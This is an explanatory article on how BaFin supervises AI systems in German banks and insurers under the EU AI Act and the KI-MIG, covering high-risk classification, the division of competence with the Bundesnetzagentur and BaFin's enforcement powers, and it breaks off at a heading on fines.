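# BaFin as market-surveillance authority for financial institutions under the EU AI Act

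## What the AI Act requires of banks and insurers, and why financial supervisors check it

BaFin, the Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht, supervises Germany's banks, insurers and securities business. Since 29 July 2026 it has also checked whether AI systems in regulated finance comply with the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest requirements are those for "high-risk" systems, and they start on 2 December 2027. In finance they mainly concern credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance.

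BaFin's new task is based on the KI-MIG, a German law of 22 July 2026 that names the authorities responsible for the AI Act. The general role went to the Federal Network Agency, which announced on the day the law took effect that it had become Germany's market surveillance authority, single point of contact and point for complaints (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The role for a financial supervisor comes from the AI Act itself.

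Market surveillance comes from product-safety law. EU law defines it as the work authorities do to ensure that products meet the applicable rules and to protect the public interest behind those rules. The AI Act extends it to software by treating an AI system as a product. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Market surveillance* page describes how an authority checks samples of products and their technical papers, follows up complaints, and imposes measures where it finds a breach. BaFin likewise does not check every AI system in every financial firm, according to Fiedler (2026) in *KI verlässt das Innovationslabor*.

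Prudential supervision, BaFin's older role, is the continuous oversight of a firm's soundness, governance and risk management. In this role, BaFin checks whether a bank can bear its risks. A credit model can pass that check and still fail the AI Act. For example, a model might forecast defaults well overall but underrate applicants from one ethnic group. This may not threaten the bank's solvency, but the Act's rules on data quality and bias are meant to address it.

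The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional activity. A bank that builds its own scoring model and runs it on its own loan applicants is both, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supply "for own use" (amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A bank that buys a finished model from a software house is only a deployer, and the software house has the heavier duties of a provider. The bank can still become a provider under Article 25, for instance by putting its own name on the model or substantially modifying it.

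Large language models make this division less clear. The Bankenverband (2025), the association of Germany's private banks, complained in a position paper that a bank building a high-risk system on another company's model might have the provider's duties without the information needed to fulfil them. Article 25(4), as amended in July 2026, requires the supplier of such a model and the provider of the high-risk system to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give.

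### Which financial systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk. Point 5(b) covers AI systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. Even sophisticated models therefore fall outside these points if they are used for lending to companies or for motor insurance.

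The European Commission's *Essential Services* page, part of its online help desk for the Act, gives examples of less obvious cases. A score that a credit agency computes and passes to a lender or landlord is in scope even though the agency does not make the decision. Tools are out of scope if they only value collateral, monitor credit exposure for internal prudential purposes after the loan has been paid out, or decide on margin credit for securities trading, which the Commission does not regard as an essential service. In insurance, a system that predicts the yearly medical costs of a risk group and uses them to set a premium is high-risk. Systems for handling health insurance claims are not, although a refused claim may hurt a customer more than a higher premium.

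The Act treats fraud detection differently in banking and insurance. The Bankenverband reads the fraud-detection exception in point 5(b) broadly, as covering systems against money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions screening and the detection of fraudulent payments, and it asked the Commission to confirm this. Point 5(c), on insurance, has no such exception. The law firm William Fry's commentary on the Commission's draft guidelines, *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, concludes that an insurance pricing system stays high-risk even if it also helps to detect fraud, unless the fraud function is in fact a separate system with its own purpose.

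Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including those that do not materially influence the decision because, for example, they carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessor. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* mentions document classification and the reorganisation of information. But a listed system that profiles natural persons is always high-risk. Profiling, a term taken from EU data protection law, means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation or health. Turning an applicant's income and payment record into a score is hard to describe as anything else. In lending, the exemption is therefore useful mainly for tools that support the decision process, such as one that translates application papers.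 Under Article 6(4), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system, and hand over the assessment if an authority asks for it.

### Whether an old scorecard is AI

These requirements apply only to AI systems, and many banks still make lending decisions with scorecards based on decades-old statistical methods, usually logistic regression. Logistic regression estimates the probability p that a borrower will default from the formula ln(p/(1−p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ, where the x's are facts about the applicant, such as income or years in the same job, and the b's are weights that a computer fits to data on past loans. The weights then stay fixed, and anyone can read off what each fact contributed.

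The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. Read literally, the definition might cover a scorecard, since its weights are derived from data rather than written by a programmer. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition are narrower. They exclude basic data processing and simple prediction systems. They also list linear and logistic regression among the established methods that fall outside the definition, although that passage is about mathematical optimisation, not lending.

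The Bankenverband concludes from this that the regression methods long established in credit checks are not AI systems, a somewhat more confident reading than the passage supports. The association also argues that such methods have very little capacity to learn and are fully traceable, so they lack the risks peculiar to AI. It concedes that too narrow a definition would invite circumvention. Another objection is that a fully traceable formula may still disadvantage people, for instance through a variable that acts as a proxy for ethnic origin, and that the result for a rejected applicant is the same whether or not the method counts as AI.

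A bank that scores consumers by logistic regression may have no high-risk duties, while a competitor that uses a neural network for the same decision has all of them. The guidelines are not binding, as the Bankenverband points out, so it wants the national authorities to apply them uniformly.

Once a system counts as AI, the next step is to classify it. In May 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). These will not be binding either, but in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day expects market surveillance authorities to use them as a benchmark. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and the Commission promised the final version by the end of the year.

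### What the duties are

The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* page describes this process as continuous and iterative. Training, validation and test data must meet quality criteria. The provider must also draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market, build in automatic logging, give deployers usable instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A quality management system must cover these duties. The provider must also assess the AI system's conformity and register it in an EU database.

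Deployers have fewer duties. They must use the system as instructed, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep its logs. Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. For most high-risk uses, this applies only to public bodies and private firms that provide public services, but it applies to every deployer of a system under points 5(b) or 5(c), including ordinary commercial banks and insurers. Before first use, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people this affects, how they could be harmed, who oversees the system and what happens if things go wrong. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the result. Since July 2026, a firm may refer to its data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where the two overlap.

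Financial firms are already subject to detailed governance rules, which the Act takes into account in several provisions. Under Article 17(4), a financial institution that is a provider meets most of the quality management duty by complying with the internal governance rules of EU financial law. It must still separately manage the AI system's risks, monitor the system after its release and report serious incidents. Squire Patton Boggs' *The EU AI Act and Respective Regulation of Financial Services* sets out the parallel provisions. Article 18(3) lets institutions keep the technical documentation with the records that financial law already requires, and Article 26(5) treats a deployer's monitoring duty as fulfilled if the firm follows its existing governance rules.

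The Bankenverband infers that existing requirements on banks probably already largely cover the AI Act's demands. This is plausible for procedures and filing, but they do not replace the rules on data quality, human oversight and accuracy or the assessment under Article 27, the parts of the Act that protect customers rather than banks.

### Why the financial supervisor, and how far

Article 74(6) of the Act makes the national financial supervisor the market surveillance authority for certain AI systems, and each part of the provision limits that assignment. The European Commission's *Article 74* page gives the consolidated version of 27 July 2026.

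It covers high-risk AI systems but not prohibited practices or the general transparency rules, so member states have to assign responsibility for those by other means.

The systems must be placed on the market, put into service or used by financial institutions that EU financial services law regulates. This covers a bank as both provider and deployer. That law does not regulate a software house that sells a scoring model to banks, so on the AI Act's wording another authority oversees the software house's duties as provider, even where BaFin checks the bank's use of the same model. Credit agencies are in a similar position. Langenbucher (2024), in *Artificial intelligence*, called this a drawback because the arrangement leaves out AI-based scoring agencies that no financial supervisor oversees, and because two authorities may read the same legal text differently.

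In the remaining cases, the competent authority is by default the one that supervises the financial institution, and a member state must justify choosing another.

The last limit is that the supervisor is competent only to the extent that the system's release or use is "in direct connection with the provision of those financial services". Credit scoring plainly meets this test. Software that a bank uses to screen job applicants does not, although Annex III also lists recruitment as high-risk, so one bank can answer to two authorities. In 2025, when the German government was planning such a split, the Bankenverband objected that it would lead to boundary disputes and duplicated work. It wanted the financial supervisors to oversee all AI in banks. The KI-MIG kept the split but used its own wording for the test.

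Article 74(7) allows a member state to name another authority instead, "in appropriate circumstances" and if it ensures coordination. Under the same paragraph, national authorities that supervise credit institutions in the common European system of banking supervision should report to the European Central Bank, which leads the supervision of the euro area's largest banks. They should report without delay any market-surveillance findings that may matter for its prudential tasks. For example, if BaFin discovered that a bank had trained its scoring model on defective data, the bank might also have misjudged its credit risk. The English text uses "should", which is weaker than the usual "shall". There is no equivalent for insurers, which the European Central Bank does not supervise.

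Recital 158, in the Act's preamble, explains why financial supervisors were chosen. EU financial law already contains governance and risk-management rules that bind institutions when they use AI. According to the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the aim is to apply and enforce the Act and financial law coherently. The recital envisages that supervisors can build market surveillance into their existing procedures. It also extends the regime to insurers, reinsurers and insurance intermediaries, for consistency and equal treatment within the sector.

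Langenbucher, a professor of banking law in Frankfurt, welcomed the choice of BaFin but saw a legal obstacle. The Act requires independent authorities, which she takes to mean independent of the government as well as of the firms they supervise. BaFin, however, is under the legal and technical supervision of the Federal Ministry of Finance. Under German constitutional law, that supervision gives BaFin its democratic legitimacy, so it cannot simply be dropped. She recommended an independent unit within BaFin for the short term and, later, perhaps a separate digital authority.

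The amendments of July 2026 did not change Article 74. They give the AI Office, the Commission's AI authority, exclusive competence over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but they exempt systems that financial institutions provide, to the extent that these fall under Article 74(6). If a large bank trained its own language model and built a credit scorer on it, BaFin would still supervise the scorer.

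### The calendar after the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made these amendments and entered into force on 27 July 2026. High-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were late. The Commission had proposed to start the transition period only once it had confirmed that standards were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Council and the Parliament both insisted on fixed dates.

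| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices, such as certain forms of social scoring; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency, including the duty to inform people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of output by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026; new bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
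| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including credit scoring and life and health insurance |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under EU product-safety law |

The Omnibus also softened the literacy duty. Firms must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

For banks and insurers, the treatment of systems already in use may matter more than the postponement. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The Bankenverband had worried that this protection covered deployers but not providers, which would have left out banks that build their own models. The English text uses the term "operators", which includes both, and recital 39 of the Omnibus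 expressly refers to providers. Under the same recital, a vendor that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline may keep selling that model unchanged without additional obligations.

A scoring system that a bank introduces in November 2027 could therefore run for years outside the high-risk rules. How long depends on what counts as a significant change, because banks regularly refit credit models as the economy and their customers change. The Act's preamble treats the term as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", meaning a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An older system never had such an assessment, so the definition is hard to apply to it. The system would probably stay exempt if the bank only refitted its weights on newer data, but probably not if the bank replaced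 decision trees with a neural network.

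## How German law divides the work between BaFin and the Bundesnetzagentur

The KI-MIG divides the supervision of AI in a bank or insurer by activity. Under § 2(1), the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible for all AI systems unless the law provides otherwise. § 2(3) makes an exception for systems that are directly connected with a regulated financial activity and belong to a firm under BaFin's supervision.

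### From the first draft to the law

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. The economics and justice ministries of Germany's previous government wrote an early draft entitled *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*. Its core was a KI-Marktüberwachungsgesetz, or KIMÜG. § 7(2) of that draft assigned market surveillance to whichever authority supervises a financial institution under EU financial services law, provided that the release or use of the AI system was directly connected with financial services. It did not mention BaFin by name. The provision closely follows Article 74(6) of the AI Act, except that it covered any AI system rather than only high-risk ones.

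The draft never became law. The new digital ministry presented its own draft on 11 September 2025, and the cabinet adopted a bill on 11 February 2026. This bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), names BaFin and lists 25 classes of firm. It again covered all AI systems, and it also covered more firms. According to the government's explanatory notes, BaFin was to be responsible even for firms that it supervises under purely national law, which goes beyond Article 74(6). Parliament only updated this clause's references to other laws.

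The extension to all AI systems means that BaFin also enforces the AI Act's bans and transparency duties. In its reply to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, the Bundesregierung (2026) defended the principle that a single authority in each sector should check the bans, the high-risk rules and the transparency duties. In the *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the Bundestag's digital committee added that the task includes the rules on monitoring systems after their release and a person's right to have an individual decision explained. The first bans already applied when the KI-MIG took effect, so BaFin had rules to enforce from the start. The transparency duties followed four days later.

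The committee heard ten experts on 23 March 2026, including the heads of the Bundesnetzagentur, the Federal Office for Information Security and the federal data protection authority. Nobody represented BaFin, the banks or the insurers. On 10 June the governing CDU/CSU and SPD approved the amended bill in committee. The AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained. The AfD complained of a new bureaucracy spread over six federal and 16 state authorities, while the Greens thought the supervisory structures were too weak.

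The law passed the Bundestag on 11 June and the Bundesrat on 10 July. The closing formula of the published text records only that the Bundesrat's constitutional rights were respected, so its formal consent was apparently not needed. The federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt) published the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) on 28 July, and the law took effect the next day, almost a year after the EU deadline.

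### The 25 classes of firm

§ 2(3) lists banks and other institutions under the German Banking Act, investment firms, payment and e-money institutions, crypto-asset service providers, crowdfunding platforms, credit servicers and fund management companies. It also covers central counterparties and central securities depositories, which settle and safeguard securities trades, as well as insurers, pension funds and insurance holding companies. The list includes bodies that few people would call financial firms, such as the Pensions-Sicherungs-Verein, which pays company pensions when an employer becomes insolvent.

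BaFin is responsible for a firm in one of these classes only if it supervises the firm and the firm itself places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. A software company that sells to banks therefore remains under the Bundesnetzagentur's responsibility unless it belongs to one of these classes itself.

§ 2(3) also makes BaFin the market surveillance authority for the large banks that the European Central Bank supervises, as far as their AI is directly connected with their financial business. The Bundesregierung explains that the AI Act leaves market surveillance to national authorities and assigns none of it to the European Central Bank. The same applies to German issuers of significant asset-referenced tokens (crypto-assets whose value is tied to other assets), for which prudential supervision has moved to the European Banking Authority.

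BaFin's remit is still limited to high-risk systems for one institution, the Versorgungsanstalt des Bundes und der Länder, which provides supplementary pensions for public employees. The Bundesnetzagentur needs the finance ministry's agreement to take enforcement measures against this institution over other AI. If the two authorities do not agree within the time the Bundesnetzagentur sets, the ministry takes over the case.

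### What "directly connected" means

The KI-MIG defines neither "direct connection" nor "regulated financial activity". In the notes to its bill, the Bundesregierung gives credit scoring and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as the main examples. It says other AI systems may also qualify but names none.

The wording leaves unclear whether the AI system itself must be connected with financial services, as in § 2(3), or its release or use, as in § 2(4) and the AI Act. The difference matters for general-purpose tools. Suppose a bank uses the same language model to summarise loan applications and to draft job advertisements. If the system as a whole counts, one authority would have to be responsible for both uses. The government's notes and its later reply to the Bundesrat both refer to the use, so BaFin is more plausibly responsible for the loan summaries and the Bundesnetzagentur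 for the job advertisements.

§ 2(4) covers financial institutions that BaFin does not supervise, such as certain regional insurers under state supervision. Their existing financial supervisor also becomes their AI authority, either by law or by agreement with BaFin.

The Bundestag's digital committee added an exception for businesses licensed under §§ 34d, 34f, 34h, 34i and 34k of the Gewerbeordnung, the German trade code. These are insurance brokers and agents, investment intermediaries and advisers, and loan intermediaries. Their licences generally come from chambers of commerce or local trade offices, which might otherwise have had to build AI expertise for thousands of small businesses. In its report, the committee states explicitly that the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible for these businesses. The only reason it gives is that the amendment reflects the particular features of market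 surveillance under the AI Act.

This exception fits poorly with recital 158 of the AI Act, which includes insurance intermediaries. Germany could probably justify it under Article 74(7), which allows member states to choose another authority. But the government stated in the notes to the original bill that Germany was not using this option, and the committee did not invoke it when it added the exception.

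The following table applies the rules to five cases.

| AI system | Authority | Provision | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's credit scoring | BaFin | § 2(3) | The government's own example |
| The same bank's recruitment software | Bundesnetzagentur | § 2(1) | The government's own example |
| A private health insurer's pricing model | BaFin | § 2(3) | The government's notes on the bill |
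| An insurance broker's advice tool | Bundesnetzagentur | § 2(4), second sentence, with § 2(1) | The committee's explanation |
| A score sold by a credit bureau that BaFin does not supervise | Bundesnetzagentur, for the bureau | § 2(1) | A reading of the text |

The last answer follows from the default rule, since such a bureau is not among the 25 classes. The answer would change only if the bureau counted as a financial institution with another financial supervisor. If a bank feeds the bought score into its own lending model, BaFin can check that model, but the Bundesnetzagentur still supervises the bureau's duties as provider of the score. Similarly, when a broker uses an insurer's pricing model, BaFin would likely supervise the insurer and the Bundesnetzagentur the broker.

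It is also unclear which authority is responsible for some AI used by savings banks. Most savings banks are public-law institutions with municipal owners, and § 2(6) makes authorities under state law responsible for AI used by public bodies of the states, a term that can include municipal institutions. The Bundesregierung describes this paragraph as an exception to the Bundesnetzagentur's responsibility, which suggests that BaFin remains responsible for a savings bank's credit scoring. But read literally, § 2(6) might make a state authority, instead of the Bundesnetzagentur, responsible for the bank's recruitment software.

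### The dispute over the word "direct"

The Bundesrat partly supported the Bankenverband's wish that BaFin supervise all AI in banks. In its opinion of 27 March 2026, it proposed deleting the word "direct" from the required "direct" connection with a regulated financial activity, so that any connection would be enough for BaFin to be responsible.

The state governments accepted that credit scoring and insurance pricing pass the test, but they were worried about AI that banks use internally, for instance in financial control, risk management or human resources. Recital 158 justifies the choice of the financial supervisor partly by the existing rules on risk management, so they thought it would be odd if the supervisor had no responsibility for AI used in risk management. They also pointed to an inconsistency in the bill, since § 2(2) requires only a connection with the product, not a direct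 one, for authorities that supervise products such as machines or medical devices.

The Bundesrat also asked the government to examine whether the split would create duplicate structures. Banks and authorities would constantly have to determine what a particular system was for, and the answer could change as quickly as the technology. The Bundesrat feared that this would slow innovation and lead to laborious checks. It suggested that BaFin might also supervise the remaining AI in banks.

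The government rejected the deletion. It argued that specialised authorities already exist for areas such as employment, and that a bank's use of AI in its personnel department is no reason to change that. Otherwise, BaFin would have to acquire expertise far from its core mandate. The government also relied on Article 74(6), which itself requires a direct connection. It saw no double structure, since each system has either BaFin or the Bundesnetzagentur as its authority. It expected the responsible authority to be clear in the vast majority of cases and the remaining cases to be resolved quickly in practice.

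The argument from EU law is the weakest of these. Article 74(6) determines which systems go to the financial supervisor by default, but it does not prevent a member state from giving that supervisor a wider remit. The government had already done so by including AI systems that are not high-risk and firms that only national law regulates. Its argument about expertise is better, because a recruitment tool can discriminate in much the same way in a bank as in a car factory, and it makes sense for one authority to examine both.

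However, the reply deals mainly with human resources and hardly at all with risk management, where the Bundesrat's case was strongest. This gap may matter less in practice than it seems, because the Commission does not consider tools that only monitor a bank's credit exposure to be high-risk, so either authority would have few duties to enforce. Disputes are more likely over customer service. A chatbot that takes loan applications is presumably directly connected with lending, and one that gives out branch opening hours presumably is not, but many chatbots do both. These disputes could arise before the high-risk rules apply, because chatbots are already subject to the transparency duties.

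The government also praised its model as a "one-stop shop" because firms keep the authorities they already know. This is true of a medical device maker, but a bank that uses AI to recruit staff has to deal with a second authority.

### Whether BaFin is independent enough

Article 70(1) of the AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. Langenbucher, of the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, objects on this ground to BaFin's position under the finance ministry. The KI-MIG does not create the independent unit within BaFin that she proposed, nor does it exempt BaFin from the ministry's instructions in AI matters.

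Parliament's debate on independence concerned the separate chamber that § 4 sets up for AI in areas such as law enforcement, border control and the courts. The chamber consists of the president and vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur. It acts "completely independently" and may neither seek nor accept instructions, but the Bundesrat and the Left still doubted whether it was independent enough. The government explained that Article 74(8) of the AI Act sets a special standard for these areas, borrowed from EU data protection law for criminal justice.

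This suggests the government's likely answer on BaFin, which is that the AI Act refers to the stricter standard where it demands freedom from all instructions, and that the general duty in Article 70(1) is enough elsewhere. The notes to the bill support this interpretation. If a dispute over AI in the federal tax administration passes to the finance ministry, the government expects the ministry to act independently and impartially within the meaning of Article 70(1). If a ministry can do that, so can an authority it supervises. The Bundesnetzagentur is in a similar position, since the digital ministry has technical supervision over the part of it that handles these tasks.

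This interpretation is defensible, but it makes independence depend largely on ministries choosing not to intervene. The finance ministry could in principle instruct BaFin how to handle a case against a particular bank, and the KI-MIG would not prevent it. The earlier KIMÜG draft at least repeated the wording of Article 70(1) for the Bundesnetzagentur. The KI-MIG has no such general clause for either authority, although the duty in the AI Act still applies directly. The EU Court of Justice would ultimately decide what Article 70(1) requires.

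### How the authorities work together

§ 5 creates a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur. BaFin can ask it for expert help with complex decisions, and the centre is supposed to ensure that authorities give the same answers to general legal questions, such as when a statistical model counts as AI. It can also offer training and recommend methods for checks. The centre cannot issue instructions, as the Bundesregierung makes clear, and its recommendations are not binding.

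The digital committee added a federal-state committee on AI, in which BaFin and the other market surveillance authorities can compare actual cases. This exchange is also non-binding. If BaFin and the Bundesnetzagentur both claim responsibility for a chatbot, or both decline it, the KI-MIG has no specific procedure for deciding which of them is responsible. The two authorities or their ministries would have to agree.

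Under § 6, German authorities normally send their reports under the AI Act through the Bundesnetzagentur. BaFin may report directly to other member states and EU institutions if legal reasons prevent this. The government gives the example of EU law that provides for direct exchange between financial supervisors. BaFin can also receive complaints through the Bundesnetzagentur, which forwards those for which BaFin is responsible.

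§ 9 requires the authorities to tell each other about findings that may be relevant to the other's work. If a specific check affects both, they must also announce the measures they intend to take. So if the Bundesnetzagentur finds a defect at a software house that sells a scoring model, it should inform BaFin, because banks may be using that model. BaFin must also involve the data protection authorities and the Bundeskartellamt, the competition authority, when a case touches their responsibilities.

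The authorities may exchange personal data and trade secrets only as far as strictly necessary, whereas the KIMÜG draft required only that the exchange be necessary. BaFin's staff have a separate duty of secrecy, which continues after they leave. This duty does not prevent BaFin from passing information to authorities that need it for their work under the AI Act, to the European Central Bank, or to the Bundesbank for banking supervision. German recipients must also keep the information secret, and foreign bodies may receive it only if comparable rules apply to them.

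Cybersecurity has separate rules in § 10 because financial firms are already subject to DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which governs their IT risks. For most high-risk systems, the Bundesnetzagentur draws up test criteria with the authority responsible for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Until Germany names that authority, the Federal Office for Information Security fills the role. For financial entities under DORA, BaFin instead writes its own criteria, with the agreement of the other two authorities.

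The other two authorities must both agree to BaFin's criteria for the AI Act, so either can veto them, but neither has a veto over BaFin's work under DORA. The binding text in the Bundesgesetzblatt gives BaFin the task of writing the criteria. The notes to the government's bill reverse these roles, with the other two authorities writing the criteria and BaFin agreeing to them.

### When the government must review the division

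The digital committee also inserted § 19, which requires two evaluations of the new structure. The government must carry out the first by 29 January 2028, 18 months after the law's entry into force and about eight weeks after the high-risk duties start. It can cover how the authorities have prepared, exchanged information and handled the bans and transparency duties, but there will be almost no experience of supervising credit scoring or insurance pricing under the high-risk rules to assess.

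The second evaluation is due by 29 July 2029, nearly 20 months after those duties begin. It must cover what firms, consumer organisations and trade unions think of the structure, how well the authorities cooperate, and whether they have enough money, staff and technology. The government must involve the Bundesnetzagentur in both evaluations, along with a "representative selection" of the other authorities. The law does not expressly require BaFin to be among them.

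## How BaFin can investigate, order changes and impose fines

§ 11 of the KI-MIG gives BaFin the powers of a market surveillance authority under both EU product-safety law and the AI Act. The following case is invented. A bank with an annual turnover of €2 billion builds its own AI scoring tool and starts using it in January 2028, in Germany and at its Austrian branch. The bank is therefore both provider and deployer, and all the duties for high-risk systems apply. In March the tool gives a low score to a woman applying for a consumer loan, and the bank rejects her application. She suspects that the tool disadvantages people of her ethnic origin. When she asks for reasons, she receives a standard letter.

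### The complaint

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer, such as a bank, if a high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their fundamental rights. The bank must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which a standard letter hardly does. However, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. EU data protection and consumer credit law give borrowers similar rights when a lender assesses them automatically, so the bank could argue that Article 86 does not apply.

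Article 85 allows anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act to complain to the market surveillance authority. The applicant does not need to know that this is BaFin, because under § 8 of the KI-MIG she can write to the Bundesnetzagentur, which forwards her complaint to BaFin and tells her so. If she writes to BaFin directly, BaFin keeps the complaint and sends the Bundesnetzagentur a copy. Because she alleges discrimination, the Bundesnetzagentur would probably also forward it to the federal anti-discrimination agency.

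BaFin must take the complaint into account in its market surveillance, but Article 85 does not entitle her to any particular measure. The KI-MIG also does not allow BaFin to award her damages or the loan. She would have to go to a civil court for that.

BaFin could also learn of the problem from inside the bank. The implementing law extends Germany's whistleblower protection to reports of AI Act breaches, which would cover an analyst who reported the pattern in the data. The bank might also have to report the problem itself, because the Act's definition of a "serious incident", in the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Providers must normally report such incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

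### Documents, inspections and source code

BaFin would probably start by using its power under Article 14 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general market-surveillance regulation, to demand documents, technical specifications and data. In this case it would want the technical documentation, the logs of the rejected application and the fundamental-rights impact assessment.

Kilian (2026) pointed out in a statement to the Bundestag that BaFin already has experience validating AI components in credit-risk models, and argued that it needs to adapt this practice rather than build a new one. This argument is convincing for checking a model's accuracy but less so for detecting discrimination, which a test of how well the model predicts defaults can easily miss.

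BaFin can also inspect the bank without notice. Under § 11(3), it may enter premises only during normal business hours, except to prevent urgent dangers to public safety and order. Under § 11(2), it can inspect remotely through a programming interface, a connection that lets one computer system query another. For example, BaFin could submit pairs of fictitious applications identical except for the postcode and compare the scores. Article 14 also allows authorities to obtain samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them.

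BaFin may use outside specialists, particularly for technical work. In another statement to the Bundestag, Pawelczyk (2026) criticised the lack of defined safeguards for these specialists and called for consultation on remote access. § 11 contains no rules on their qualifications or conflicts of interest. Trade secrets are better protected, because BaFin's duty of secrecy also binds the people it commissions.

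Article 74(12) of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to give the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as relevant and necessary for its tasks. Access can be remote, subject to security safeguards.

Access to source code is harder to obtain. Article 74(13) requires a reasoned request and two further conditions:

- BaFin needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements.
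- BaFin has exhausted the tests and audits that are possible with the provider's data and documentation, or they have proved insufficient.

BaFin would therefore have to run its postcode test before it could ask for the source code. This order makes sense for a scoring tool, because a trained model's behaviour depends mainly on its data and learned weights, so the source code may reveal little about discrimination. The Act does not define source code, so the bank and BaFin could disagree about whether it includes those weights.

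In practice, the bank probably does not record its customers' ethnic origin, so nobody can simply compare rejection rates. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, again only where strictly necessary.

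### Correction, withdrawal and notice to other states

Suppose BaFin finds that the tool gives lower scores to applicants from certain districts without predicting defaults any better, and that the bank never tested it for bias. Under Article 79, an authority must formally evaluate an AI system when it has sufficient reason to believe that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. BaFin must then check the tool against all the Act's requirements and cooperate with the authorities that protect fundamental rights.

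If BaFin finds a breach, it must order the bank to correct, withdraw or recall the system. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching further customers in the supply chain, while recall includes taking it out of service or disabling it. If the bank built the tool for itself, it can realistically only repair it or switch it off. BaFin sets the deadline, which may not exceed 15 working days. That is very little time to retrain and test a credit model, so the bank might have to go back to an older scorecard in the meantime.

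Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 requires BaFin to give the bank reasons for its order and, unless the matter is urgent, at least ten working days to comment beforehand. If the bank misses the deadline for correction, BaFin can prohibit or restrict the use of the tool. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, it can also demand measures against a system that complies with the Act but still poses a risk.

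Because the bank also uses the credit-scoring tool in Austria, BaFin must inform the European Commission and the other member states of what it has found and ordered. Under § 7 of the KI-MIG, this notice goes through the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The German government chose this route because the institute already transmits such notices under many EU product rules.

If BaFin itself has to ban the tool, it must also notify the Commission and the other member states of the ban. The ban counts as justified if none of them objects within three months, or within 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. The other member states must then take appropriate measures of their own.

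### Why the bank must obey before a court decides

Under § 11(7), neither an objection nor a lawsuit suspends BaFin's orders or the coercive measures it threatens or imposes to enforce them. The bank would have to switch the tool off even while challenging the order, although it could ask an administrative court for interim relief.

By contrast, an objection or lawsuit normally suspends an order from the Bundesnetzagentur, unless the agency specifically orders immediate enforcement in the individual case. If the bank had bought the tool from a software house, the software house could therefore delay a Bundesnetzagentur order by objecting to it, while the bank would have to comply at once with BaFin's order over the same defect.

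The government justifies giving BaFin's AI orders immediate effect by the public's sensitivity about the integrity and stability of the financial market and by the need to protect customers and creditors. It also wanted these orders to match most of BaFin's orders under banking and insurance law, which already take effect immediately. The stability argument is weak here, since a biased scoring tool is unlikely to cause a run on a bank. Consumer protection is a better reason, because the bank would otherwise continue to reject people unfairly while the case was pending. But the same argument could be made for recruitment software, for which the Bundesnetzagentur has to justify immediate enforcement case by case.

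### Two tiers of fines

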